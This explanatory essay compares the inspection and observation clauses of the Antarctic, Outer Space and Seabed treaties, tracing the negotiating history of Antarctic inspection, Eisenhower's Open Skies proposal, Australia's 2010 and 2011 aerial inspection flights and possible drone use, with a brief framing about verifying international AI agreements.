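# Inspection and observation rights in the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, and what they suggest for verifying AI agreements

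## What do the three inspection clauses say?

A treaty that forbids a weapon or a military activity usually also gives its members a way to check whether the others are complying, which is called verification. Between 1959 and 1971, the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments agreed to three treaties that banned some or all military uses of Antarctica, outer space and the ocean floor, where hardly anyone lived or worked. Each treaty has a verification clause, but the clauses differ sharply in what they let one state do at another's site. They are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because states that agreed to limit its development would also have to settle who may enter whose laboratories and data centres, and with how much warning.

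Verification takes two main forms. In an on-site inspection, people enter a place where a forbidden activity might occur and look for it, which the other side must have agreed to allow. With national technical means, a state uses its own remote sensors, such as satellites and sonar, to check on others without entering their sites. It doesn't need their consent to observe them from orbit, but satellites can detect only what is observable from there.

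### What each treaty forbids, and where

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959, United Nations Treaty Series) reserves the area south of 60° South latitude, including ice shelves, for peaceful purposes only. Article I prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article V also prohibits nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Military personnel and equipment are allowed for research or other peaceful purposes, so a soldier's presence at a station does not by itself breach the treaty.

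The scope of the ban depends partly on how Article I is read. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after China opened a new Antarctic station in 2024, was written by the official who led a US inspection in Antarctica in 2020. He points out that Article I introduces its prohibitions with "inter alia" (among other things), and he reads this to mean that military measures are only one of the ways a state could use Antarctica for non-peaceful purposes. If he is right, inspectors would have to judge much more than whether a station keeps weapons.

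Article IV of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) contains two bans of different strength. The weaker one forbids states to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or anywhere else in space, but does not prohibit conventional weapons in orbit. The stronger one covers the Moon and other celestial bodies and is close to the Antarctic rule. States may use them only for peaceful purposes and may not build military bases, test weapons or hold military manoeuvres there, though military personnel may take part in research.

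The *Seabed Treaty* (1971) forbids the least of the three treaties. Its members agree not to place nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, or structures "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons" on or under the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. Within that zone, the ban does not apply to the coastal state, and it applies to other states only outside the coastal state's territorial waters. The treaty does not restrict conventional military uses of the seabed.

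### Antarctica: any place, at any time

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives the right to inspect only to the Consultative Parties, the members that may take part in decisions at the treaty's Consultative Meeting, which is now held every year. *Antarctic Treaty*, an overview by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, obscures this limit by stating that "any Contracting Party" may appoint observers. The Australian Antarctic Program correctly describes the right as belonging to each Consultative Party.

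The twelve original signatories have this status automatically. Under Article IX, a state that joined later has it only while it shows its interest in Antarctica through "substantial scientific research activity", such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. The Chilean international lawyer Ferrada (2026) explains two further requirements in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*. The applicant must have joined the Madrid Protocol, the treaty's 1991 environmental agreement, and no existing Consultative Party may object. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM 48) (Results)* (2026), counts 58 parties to the treaty as of April 2026, of which 29 are Consultative. The other 29 must accept inspection but have no right to inspect. Canada, Belarus and Türkiye asked for Consultative status at the 48th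 meeting, in Hiroshima in May 2026, but Ferrada reports that none of them got it.

Article VII(1) of the Antarctic Treaty covers the inspectors, whom the treaty calls observers. They must be nationals of the state that appoints them. That state has to give the observers' names to the other Consultative Parties and tell them when an appointment ends, but it does not have to give a destination, date or reason for an inspection.

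Paragraph 2 grants each observer "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of Antarctica. Paragraph 3 gives the host the corresponding duty to keep all stations, installations and equipment "open at all times to inspection". Together they allow unannounced inspection, meaning an on-site inspection that the inspected party has no right to be told about beforehand. The article does not use the word "unannounced", but the US State Department's introduction to *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* describes the provision as allowing "on-site no-warning inspections". According to CSIS, inspectors who tell a station shortly before they arrive do so as a courtesy.

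Ships and aircraft are more protected from inspection than buildings. Article VII(3) opens them to inspection only where they load or unload cargo or people, and Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas within the treaty area. Under the checklists that the Consultative Meeting recommended in 1995, reproduced in *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*, observers may board a ship as of right only if it flies the flag of a treaty party and is at such a point. Otherwise they need the master's explicit consent. Ships at sea south of 60° are therefore an exception to observers' otherwise total access.

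Under paragraph 4, the same 29 states may also observe any area from aircraft at any time.

Paragraph 5 requires every party, Consultative or not, to tell all the others in advance about its expeditions, its occupied stations and any military personnel or equipment it means to bring in. Observers can compare these notices with what they find, but states have been careless about filing them. CSIS reports that by the 2023 Consultative Meeting only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed their annual report in each of the previous ten years, and that hardly any party supplied the required information on military personnel and equipment. The Hiroshima meeting adopted a resolution recommending that governments "redouble efforts" to use the electronic reporting system, according to the host communiqué from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

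Under Article VIII, observers and the staff who accompany them are subject only to the jurisdiction of the state of which they are nationals for anything they do in carrying out their functions. This protects them where jurisdiction is disputed. Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlap. Article IV freezes all of the claims without deciding who is right, so two governments could both think their criminal law applies in the same place. A British observer at a station in a sector that Argentina claims remains under British jurisdiction alone. If states still disagree over jurisdiction, they must consult immediately.

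Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty requires that observers' reports go to the Consultative Parties. It also lets states use their rights from the day the treaty enters into force, even without agreed detailed rules for inspections, so no state could stall inspections by refusing to negotiate procedures.

The Antarctic Treaty sets no penalty after an adverse inspection report and names no body to rule on a breach. It has a secretariat in Buenos Aires, but NTI notes that no administrative body oversees the treaty's implementation. Under Article XI, the states in a dispute must consult and seek a settlement by peaceful means of their own choice. The dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if all of them consent, and if they do not, they must keep trying to settle it.

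The Madrid Protocol, in force since 1998, later applied the same inspection system to environmental protection. Under *Article 14*, the Consultative Parties are to arrange inspections "individually or collectively" in accordance with Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty. Article 14 also lets the Consultative Meeting designate its own observers, under procedures it would first have to establish. This is the only provision in the Antarctic texts under which an inspector need not be chosen by a single state.

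### The Moon: a visit by appointment

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens "all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". This means that a state gives access only to those that give it access in return. It is unclear from the wording what this requires of a state that has no lunar station to open. But every party, not just a select group, may send representatives, and it need not circulate their names first.

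The second sentence requires "reasonable advance notice of a projected visit" so that the two sides can consult and take "maximum precautions" to ensure safety and avoid disturbing normal operations at the facility. The article does not specify how many hours or days of notice are required. It also does not give the host an express right to refuse a visit, or the visitor any right to arrive unannounced.

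Article XII also covers less than the ban in Article IV. Article IV forbids weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but Article XII opens to inspection only what is on a celestial body, so no party has a treaty right to examine another's satellite. The closest provision is Article X, which requires states to consider requests to observe the flight of the space objects they launch, on conditions the states concerned must agree on. States have to rely on national technical means to verify the ban in orbit.

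The Outer Space Treaty also requires no report after a visit and sets out no steps for a state whose representatives have seen something suspicious. Article IX lets a party request consultation about "potentially harmful interference" with peaceful activities in space, but that is a different complaint from a hidden weapon. The treaty has no clause on settling disputes, so a state with a grievance would have to rely on ordinary diplomacy and the United Nations.

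The Outer Space Treaty has about twice as many parties as the Antarctic Treaty. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space counted 116 parties as of 1 January 2025 in *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* page, which NTI stopped updating in April 2026, gives the same number and lists 23 more states that have signed but not ratified. A 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Outer Space Treaty* gives 118, so two states may have joined since the UN count, but 116 is the last official figure.

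### The seabed: observation first, inspection by agreement

Article III of the Seabed Treaty grants a modest right of verification and adds a procedure to it. Paragraph 1 lets every party verify "through observations" what other parties do on the seabed beyond the twelve-mile zone, provided that it does not interfere with those activities. Observation here means looking from outside, with no right to board, open or dismantle anything. The right also does not cover the strip inside the zone where the ban can still apply to foreign states.

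Under paragraph 2, if a state still has "reasonable doubts" after observing an activity, it and the state responsible for the activity must consult. If the doubts persist, the doubting state notifies all the other parties, and the states concerned cooperate on "such further procedures for verification as may be agreed", which may include inspection of the object or installation. The phrase "as may be agreed" means that a state under suspicion must cooperate but can decline any particular inspection by not agreeing to it. Other parties in the region, and any other party that asks, may join the consultations, and the state that began the procedure must send a report to all parties at the end.

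Paragraph 3 covers objects on the ocean floor that have no visible owner. The state that finds one must first ask the parties in the region, and any other parties, whose it is. If the owner is identified, the consultations in paragraph 2 follow. If not, the finder may carry out further verification, including inspection, and must invite the states of the region to take part. The Seabed Treaty lets a state inspect without an agreement on how to do so only in this case, when there is no known owner to agree with.

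Paragraph 4 lets a party take a serious question that consultation has not resolved to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action there, including the United States and Russia, the two states the treaty's drafters had most reason to worry about. Paragraph 5 allows a party to verify by "its own means", with the help of another party, or through international procedures within the United Nations. In practice, "its own means" amounts to national technical means, which favours states with the ships and sensors to search deep water. Paragraph 6 repeats the rule against interference and adds a duty to respect the freedoms of the high seas and coastal states' rights over their continental shelves.

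The Seabed Treaty entered into force on 18 May 1972, once 22 governments had ratified it, including the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. States that join file their documents with those three governments rather than with a secretariat.

### The clauses side by side

The three clauses differ largely in when the inspected state consents. A party to the Antarctic Treaty consents once, on joining, and has no say over the timing of later visits, which makes the Antarctic clause the only one that allows unannounced inspection. On the Moon, a host has accepted visits in principle but can expect to discuss each one beforehand. On the seabed, the owner, if known, must agree to each inspection.

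| | Antarctic Treaty, Article VII | Outer Space Treaty, Article XII | Seabed Treaty, Article III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look | Consultative Parties, through observers of their own nationality | Representatives of any party | Any party, alone, with another's help or through the United Nations |
| At what | All areas, stations, installations and equipment; ships and aircraft where they load or unload | Stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies; nothing in orbit | Activities on and under the seabed beyond the twelve-mile zone |
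| Notice | Observers' names only; none of the visit itself | Reasonable advance notice of each visit | None for observation; inspection of a known owner's installation only by agreement |
| Reciprocity | Not a condition | A condition | Not a condition |
| Aircraft | Aerial observation anywhere, at any time | No provision | No mention; a state may use "its own means" |
| After a suspicion | Observers' report goes to the Consultative Parties; no further steps laid down | No steps laid down | Consultation, notice to all parties, further steps by agreement, then a report |
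| Where a dispute ends | Peaceful means of the parties' choice; International Court of Justice only if all consent | No clause | UN Security Council |

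## How did open inspection get into the Antarctic Treaty?

Open inspection got into the Antarctic Treaty because the United States would not sign without it. The Soviet Union raised little objection. The seven governments that claimed Antarctic territory (Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway) had more to lose, since each would have to let foreign officials into its stations at any time, on land it regarded as its own.

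### An American condition

In early 1958, scientists from twelve countries were working in Antarctica as part of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme, and officials in Washington were debating what should follow it. Minutes of a National Security Council meeting, put online by the advocacy group ICAAD, show that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want the Soviet Union in any joint arrangement. Admiral Burke, speaking for them, cited the "unhappy experience" of negotiating with the Russians. Quarles, the acting defence secretary, said everyone would like to exclude the Soviet Union but agreed it couldn't be done. Secretary of State Dulles supported the policy under discussion, which, according to the minutes, was largely the work of one of his own diplomats, Ambassador Paul Daniels.

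The Joint Chiefs lost the argument, but their distrust helps explain the demand for inspection. If the United States had to share the continent with the Soviet Union, it would want to see for itself what Soviet expeditions were building there.

In May 1958, President Eisenhower invited the other eleven governments to negotiate, warning that Antarctica might otherwise become a source of "political rivalries", as Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported. Their representatives held about sixty secret meetings in Washington before the formal conference. *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59* (Beck, 1985) describes the first 26 meetings and the origins of the draft treaty, using the papers of Admiral Dufek, a former Defense Department official.

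The observer article dates from the 26th meeting, on 11 November 1958, when the US delegation submitted draft articles, including one that provided for observers to ensure the peaceful use of Antarctica. It evidently limited how many observers a state could appoint, because the two superpowers later discussed removing the limit. The public knew little of this. Shortly before the conference opened, informants told reporters that there was no draft treaty, only ten agreed principles, according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive.

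By October 1959, inspection was a firm US condition for joining the treaty. The *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, which went to the US delegation with its instructions, lists the provisions without which the United States would not join. They include "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica" and a freeze on the legal status of territorial claims. The paper also names the seven claimants and the Soviet Union as essential signatories. The United States therefore needed agreement on inspection from the states with the most reason to resist it.

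Under the same paper, the delegation was to support several other provisions strongly, but the State Department would decide during the conference whether to insist on them. Two of these provisions help explain the limits of the final text. The United States wanted the International Court of Justice to have compulsory jurisdiction over disputes that consultation had failed to settle, but had to accept jurisdiction by consent. It also wanted the treaty to exclude the high seas, which suggests that protecting ships at sea from inspection was not a reluctant US concession to the Soviet Union.

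### How the Soviet Union responded

The Soviet Union had accepted the principle of observers well before the conference. On 28 April 1959, Daniels and Filippov, the first secretary at the Soviet embassy, agreed that both sides might be willing to drop any limit on the number of observers. The final article sets no limit, which mattered because a small group of observers could have visited very little of a continent of about 5.5 million square miles.

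On 11 May, the Soviet ambassador, Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch to discuss the remaining differences. He expected no major difficulties with the observer article, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). Daniels suggested that the treaty allow military personnel to take part in inspections, and Menshikov showed no sign of disagreement. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments still disagreed only about which other states could join the treaty and how to settle disputes.

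Daniels wrote this account himself, so it gives only the American view of the conversation. But the treaty both governments signed supports his account. The Soviet Union accepted these terms while its diplomats at the nuclear test-ban talks in Geneva were resisting foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

At the conference, Soviet delegates even cited inspection as a reason for a stricter treaty. Australia and Argentina had proposed allowing non-military nuclear explosions if the other parties were notified and consulted first. The Soviet delegation wanted a complete ban, arguing that the exception would undermine the rule on peaceful use and "complicate the problem of inspection", according to US delegation head Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*.

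The Soviet argument was sound. Under a complete ban, observers who find evidence of a nuclear explosion have found a breach. If some explosions are legal, observers must also work out what the device was for, and the traces it leaves may not show that. The final text bans all nuclear explosions unless a later international agreement sets other rules. *Full Agreement on Antarctic* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, described the outcome as an apparent Soviet victory.

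### What the claimants feared

A government normally decides which foreign officials may enter its territory. If Australia let Soviet observers into an Australian station without requiring permission, another government could later cite this as evidence that Australia did not exercise sovereignty there. A record of inspections could also have supported future claims by the United States and the Soviet Union, which had made none but reserved the right to do so.

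Australia had already faced a similar problem during the International Geophysical Year, when the Soviet Union, without asking permission, set up a base called Mirny in the sector that Australia claims. The Press reported that the American congressman John Pillion later told a Senate committee that Australia had then felt obliged to invite the Soviet expedition to stay, to avoid an open dispute. Pillion was arguing against the treaty and had reason to make the episode sound humiliating. Still, it shows how a foreign presence could force a claimant either to protest or to appear to give way.

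Some claimants feared Soviet bases more than foreign observers. Beck's *Fifty years on* reports that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, heard such fears when he visited Australia and New Zealand in February 1958. Beck doubts that the threat was realistic, given the range of missiles and submarines at the time and the difficulty of operating in Antarctica. He thinks governments cared more about denying their rivals an advantage than about putting weapons there themselves. A catalogue entry at Stellenbosch University shows that Britain, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa had discussed neutralising the continent at talks in London in September 1957, months before Eisenhower's invitation.

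These governments stood to gain from a right of inspection that they could use themselves. Australia couldn't realistically evict the Soviet expedition from Mirny, but under Article VII it could send observers to look inside. It also expected to learn more because the treaty required its parties to share information. The government told the Senate that it was learning about other countries' work unofficially, through meetings of scientists, and that ratification would bring a "complete exchange of information" (Australian Parliament, Hansard, 1960).

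### How the freeze on claims made inspection acceptable

Article IV removed most of the legal risk for claimants in admitting inspectors. Under its first paragraph, a state does not renounce its claim by joining the treaty. Under its second, nothing done while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying a claim". This includes inspections, so a claimant does not weaken its legal position by admitting foreign observers, and the observers' government does not strengthen its own, however often it inspects.

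The article also protects states that reject the claims. Under paragraph 1(c), signing the treaty does not affect a state's position on whether it recognises another's claim. According to Phleger (1959), *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*, France tried to remove this protection on the second day of the conference. The US delegation replied that the protection was essential. The delegation would accept wording that protected the claimants, but expected equal protection for states that did not recognise their claims. The French representative agreed to consult his government again, and the clause stayed in.

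If France had succeeded, other governments might have argued that the United States had implicitly accepted the claims by signing. An American inspection of a French station could then have looked like a visit that France permitted on French soil. With the clause in place, the inspection can go ahead without the two governments agreeing on whether the land is French. France can hold that it has agreed by treaty to admit observers to its territory, while the United States can hold that its observers are on land that belongs to no state.

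### Who could send observers, and whose law they were under

The treaty requires observers to be nationals of the state that appoints them. This gave the United States what its position paper had asked for, inspection by its own people rather than by an international body it would have to trust. It also meant that inspections could start without anyone having to create, fund and staff such a body. Claimants had another reason to favour national observers, which was that they did not look like a first step towards international administration of the continent. Beck notes that some commentators later criticised the treaty for failing to internationalise Antarctica.

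Requiring observers to be nationals of the state that sent them also made it simpler to decide whose law applied to them. Without a special rule, a claimant might have tried to prosecute an observer for something done during an inspection. The observer's government would then have had to accept the prosecution, which could imply recognition of the claim, or reject it and start the kind of dispute that Article IV was meant to prevent. Article VIII avoids this by leaving observers under the jurisdiction of their own state.

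Claimants gave up very little in return. Article VIII covers only observers, exchanged scientists and their accompanying staff, and leaves unchanged each government's position on jurisdiction over "all other persons in Antarctica". Australia could thus exempt a visiting Soviet observer from its law without conceding jurisdiction over the Soviet mechanics and cooks at Mirny.

The limit on which states may send observers is connected to the dispute over who could join the treaty. Menshikov argued in May 1959 that other interested countries should be able to join once the treaty was concluded. The United States did not want members with "a merely political interest in Antarctica", or governments outside the United Nations and its specialised agencies. The second condition would keep out communist governments it did not recognise. The final treaty lets any UN member join, and other states if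 the Consultative Parties unanimously invite them, but later members may send observers only if they conduct research in Antarctica.

This arrangement gave each side part of what it wanted. Membership was fairly open, as the Soviet Union had urged, but a state with no Antarctic programme could not use inspections to harass those that had one. The arrangement also means that a state that joins later and gains the right to inspect will normally have expeditions or stations that others can inspect. Inspection is therefore largely reciprocal in practice, although the treaty does not make reciprocity a condition of access.

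### The fight in the US Senate

The twelve governments signed the treaty on 1 December 1959. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Antarctic Treaty*, Eisenhower said that a large area of the world would be used only for peaceful purposes, "assured by a system of inspection". By the time the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held its hearing on 14 June 1960, relations with Moscow had soured. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and a summit in Paris had collapsed.

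The opponents argued much as the Joint Chiefs had two years earlier. Senator Clair Engle of California objected that the treaty would put the Soviet Union on an equal footing in Antarctica, and wanted the United States to claim 80 per cent of the continent instead. Pillion argued that the Soviet Union had no legal basis for a claim and that the United States should obtain territory by purchase, mutual recognition and agreement. Senator Ernest Gruening of Alaska opposed ratification, but asked the Senate at least to wait until a new administration could review the treaty. Several witnesses called it a "giveaway". In The Press's account of the hearing, none of them objected to inspection itself.

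Supporters of the treaty saw inspection as a possible model for disarmament elsewhere. The Press (1959) had already described it as "the world's first international inspection system" against armaments in Antarctica. That overstated its novelty, since Allied inspectors had policed German disarmament after the First World War, although Germany had been defeated and had little choice. A New Zealand newspaper editorial of 21 June 1960 complained that witnesses before the Senate committee were reviving old arguments against a system that people had until recently applauded as "a possible precursor of worldwide disarmament machinery". This hope appeared in an editorial from a claimant country, not in evidence to the Senate, and nobody had yet carried out an inspection under the treaty.

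The committee approved the treaty unanimously that same day (The Press, 1960). The full Senate was more divided. On 10 August, Engle moved to postpone the matter until January 1961 and lost by 56 votes to 29 (Voteview, *86th Congress > Senate > Vote 389*, 1960). Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators present, or 57 of those 85, so the treaty would have failed by one vote if everyone who voted for delay had also voted against it. Enough of them evidently did not, because the United States ratified it on 18 August (State Department, *Editorial Note*). The treaty took effect on 23 June 1961, after all twelve signatories had ratified it (Kennedy, *Statement by the President Upon the Entry Into Force*, 1961).

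The US Navy then had to prepare for foreign observers to inspect its own ships. According to Owen's *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica*, ships supplying the American stations began to carry only code equipment that an observer could see without compromising secrets, or with only a compromise that the Navy could fix. One ship's crew also asked what to do about its other classified papers and books. Article VII did not answer this directly, since it grants access to places and equipment but does not mention documents.

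## Where did the right to observe Antarctica from the air come from, and who has used it?

Article VII(4) of the Antarctic Treaty adds a right of aerial observation to the right to inspect on the ground. Four years before the treaty, President Eisenhower had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow observation flights over each other's territory, but the Soviet Union refused. There is little evidence that this proposal led directly to the Antarctic clause, though the ideas are similar. States have made little use of the clause. The best-documented flights are two that Australia made over unoccupied Russian stations, in 2010 and 2011.

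### What Eisenhower offered in 1955

Eisenhower made his offer, which became known as Open Skies, on 21 July 1955 at a summit in Geneva with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France. *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (Eisenhower, 1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", then let each other photograph their territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. The aim was to make it harder to prepare a surprise attack in secret. Eisenhower did not offer to cut any weapons, and he admitted that his government knew of no inspection method that could ensure nuclear weapons were eliminated.

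The idea came from a panel of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to Eisenhower, had gathered at a marine base in Virginia. *Open Skies* (Boulden 1990) reports that the panel wanted a proposal that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If Moscow refused, the United States could begin a large arms programme to protect its lead. Secretary of State Dulles accepted the plan only on the evening before the speech, because it promised drama and substance at no risk to the United States.

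In August 1955, the United States explained to a UN disarmament subcommittee how the flights would work. Each country would use its own aircraft and cameras and carry a representative of the host country on every flight. The two sides would negotiate entry and exit points, and observers on the ground would help check the blueprints.

### Why Moscow refused

Bulganin, the Soviet premier, at first said the proposal seemed to have merit. Later that day Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower that he disagreed and that the plan was plain espionage. Dulles (1955) reported in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* that Khrushchev, Marshal Zhukov and Foreign Minister Molotov had all reacted very negatively. They called the flights an extension of existing intelligence work and no substitute for banning atomic weapons and reducing armaments.

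Soviet officials also objected that the plan left out American bases abroad and the forces of other countries. Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, that the Soviet Union and the United States were so vast that either could hide anything from aerial cameras. This was hard to reconcile with the charge of espionage, since photographs that revealed nothing would have been little use to spies. The charge of espionage was the more serious objection, because the Soviet Union kept far more of its military activity secret than the United States did, and an equal exchange of photographs would have exposed more of its secrets.

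In November 1956 Moscow did offer to consider aerial photography in Europe, up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two military blocs. The two sides spent much of 1957 arguing about zones. For the Far East and the western United States, the Soviet Union proposed opening about 7.1 million square kilometres on each side, but as Boulden explains, equal areas were not necessarily of equal value. Access to a stretch of Siberia with few bases or factories was a poor exchange for access to American territory with many.

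In August 1957 the Western powers suggested opening the whole of the Soviet Union, Canada and the continental United States to aerial inspection. If Moscow refused, they would accept a zone north of the Arctic Circle, provided that Moscow also accepted one in Europe. The Soviet Union replied that flights over "barren, sparsely-inhabited stretches of the Arctic" would yield no useful information. The United States then took an Arctic plan to the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's eleven members voted for it on 2 May 1958, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

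### Is Article VII(4) a descendant of Open Skies?

On 3 May 1958, the day after the veto, the White House published Eisenhower's invitation to negotiate about Antarctica. Eisenhower (1958), *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, called for the continent's "vast uninhabited wastes" to be used only for peaceful purposes. The National Security Council had already been debating Antarctic policy for months, so the veto cannot have prompted the invitation, although the dates suggest that Washington turned to Antarctica because it had been blocked in the Arctic.

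The instructions for the 1959 conference don't establish a link either. In its position paper, the State Department insisted on inspection but did not mention aircraft or Open Skies. The omission is weak evidence against a link, because the paper was one of fifteen attached to the instructions and another may have dealt with flights.

American officials justified both proposals as a way to practise inspection somewhere easy before trying it somewhere harder, which is a better argument for a link. Dulles said in May 1957 that if Europe proved too difficult, he would accept any other zone large enough to test good faith and try out aerial and ground inspection. According to CSIS, Phleger, the chief US negotiator, later told the Senate that inspection in Antarctica should provide "a valuable source of practical experience".

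But Phleger was trying to win senators' votes, and the administration had also valued Antarctica for the opposite reason. The Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* reports that it liked the idea that arms control there would not affect wider disarmament talks, because the United States did not want to be bound by terms it might oppose elsewhere. On this evidence, the only link between Open Skies and Article VII(4) is an American preference for inspection.

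The Antarctic clause is also much less restrictive than the 1955 plan. It requires no host representative on board, no agreed entry points and no exchange of blueprints. It contains no explanation of why observers who already had access to all areas needed a separate right to fly over them. One practical effect is that a state claiming territory cannot tell foreign aircraft to ask permission before photographing a station, even though it regards the air above its sector as its own.

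Paragraph 2 gives the right of access to the observers themselves, but paragraph 4 gives the right of aerial observation to the states that may appoint them. Read literally, paragraph 4 does not require a named observer to be on the aircraft. That made little difference in 1959, but it helps a state that now wants to use a drone.

### Australia's two flights

In January 2010, three Australian officials set out to inspect sites in East Antarctica. One of them, a diplomat, also translated Russian and Japanese. Their first target was Molodezhnaya, a station about 800 kilometres west of Australia's Mawson station. The Soviet Union had opened Molodezhnaya in 1962, and it became one of the largest Soviet stations in Antarctica, with many widely spaced buildings and bulk fuel tanks.

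Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia makes flying inspections* (2010) explains that the team did not land because nobody was at the station and its ski-way, a snow runway 12 kilometres inland, was unusable. The inspectors stood in safety harnesses on the open rear ramp of their C-212, a small turboprop transport plane, while the pilots made several low, slow passes. Heavy snow cover made it hard to draw firm conclusions about the site's environmental state or its compliance with the Antarctic Treaty and the Madrid Protocol. Australia gave Russia a full set of the photographs to help it plan future work there.

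The following January, a different team flew over Leningradskaya, a Russian station that had been unoccupied since 1991. It stands on a nunatak, a rocky peak that rises through the ice. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Oates Land to inland*, the plane made about 20 low passes in 50 minutes, and the team again had a good view from the ramp for photographs. The article reports no findings about the station.

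The Australian Antarctic Division's summary of Australian inspections since 2010 lists these two flights as the only aerial observations. The summary doesn't cover other countries, which may also have made such flights. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) confirms that inspectors carry out far more inspections on the ground than from the air.

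### What can inspectors see from a plane?

Inspectors flying low over a station can count buildings and fuel tanks, photograph antennas and vehicles, and see whether anyone is building a runway. Smoke, fresh tracks or cleared snow would suggest that people are there, and repeated flights would show whether the station is growing. Inspectors can use these observations to check the advance notices that states must send one another, because a new building or an occupied station is hard to hide from the air.

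Inspectors in a plane can't examine the inside of a building or ask the staff what a machine is for. A photograph of an antenna, for example, will rarely show whether it serves a scientific project, a military one or both. On the 2010 expedition, the translator would have been of little help at Molodezhnaya unless the plane could land, even if the station had been occupied.

The 2010 flight over Molodezhnaya allowed no judgement on compliance, and Australian observers did not return to make one for ten years. Four of them inspected the station on the ground between 25 January and 2 February 2020, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*. It was the first ground inspection there since 1983. The Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* describes the station as a seasonal facility, much of it unused, and reports a high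 level of compliance across the sites the team visited. The Division's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast* adds that cleaning up the unused part will be difficult.

Visiting a station does not always help much, though. The 2011 team found Germany's Gondwana station empty and locked, so they could inspect only the outside, and they might have learned almost as much from a low flight.

### How the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies controlled flights

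President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. The treaty took effect in 2002 and let its members fly unarmed planes over one another's whole territory, including military sites. Because these flights crossed countries with military secrets, the treaty set rules for them that Article VII(4) does not set for flights over Antarctica.

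Each member had to accept a quota of flights every year, which was 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. The observing state had to give at least 72 hours' notice before its plane arrived and submit a flight plan at least 24 hours before takeoff. Officials from the observed state could examine the plane beforehand and travel on it, and their government could insist on supplying the aircraft itself. In Antarctica, a Consultative Party may fly its own plane without notice, as often as it can afford to.

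The 1992 treaty also limited what the sensors could record. Members could use ordinary cameras with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck, as well as infrared and radar equipment with coarser limits. Article VII(4) sets no limit on sensors. Any member of the 1992 treaty could obtain copies of the images from any flight, which gave small countries evidence they could not have collected alone. Article VII(4) does not require states to share their pictures. Australia chose to give photographs to Russia in 2010, and shared them only with Russia, the state it had observed.

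The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Treaty on Open Skies, and did so that November. It accused Russia of breaking the treaty, partly by restricting flights over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia denied this. The treaty let members obtain images from each other's flights, which made it valuable to small states. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images of its territory to the United States, did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021.

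Article VII(4) is harder to abandon than the Treaty on Open Skies, which dealt only with flights, so a government could leave it and keep its other agreements. A state that wanted to stop foreign planes from photographing its Antarctic stations would have to change or leave the Antarctic Treaty, and if it left, it would lose its say in how the continent is run.

### Drones for stations that inspectors seldom reach

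Press and McGee want Consultative Parties to inspect from the air more often. Press once directed the Australian Antarctic Division, the agency responsible for both flights. They point out that ground inspections need costly ships and aircraft, especially away from the Antarctic Peninsula, and that bad weather often disrupts them, so inspectors rarely visit many facilities and have never visited some. Press and McGee argue that aerial inspection and "new airborne technologies" could widen coverage and help states that lack large transport fleets.

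They don't name the technologies, but drones are the obvious candidate. A small drone could photograph a locked or snowbound site without putting anyone on an open ramp. But it would have to launch nearby, so a ship or plane would still have to bring the inspectors most of the way. A long-range drone would avoid this but would need a base, fuel and a crew that can operate it in polar weather. Operators would also have to avoid disturbing wildlife, which is covered by drone guidelines the Consultative Meeting adopted in 2018.

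Poorer states would need support on the ground to benefit from flights. Even Australia's inspectors depended on a network of stations. In 2010 they covered more than 12,000 kilometres, refuelling and resting at Australian bases, and in 2011 they landed first at an American runway and stayed at an Italian station. A country without such a network would need a partner to lend it a plane or a place to launch a drone. Joint flights, with the images open to all 29 Consultative Parties, would help such a country more than better equipment alone.

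### Have satellites made the flights unnecessary?

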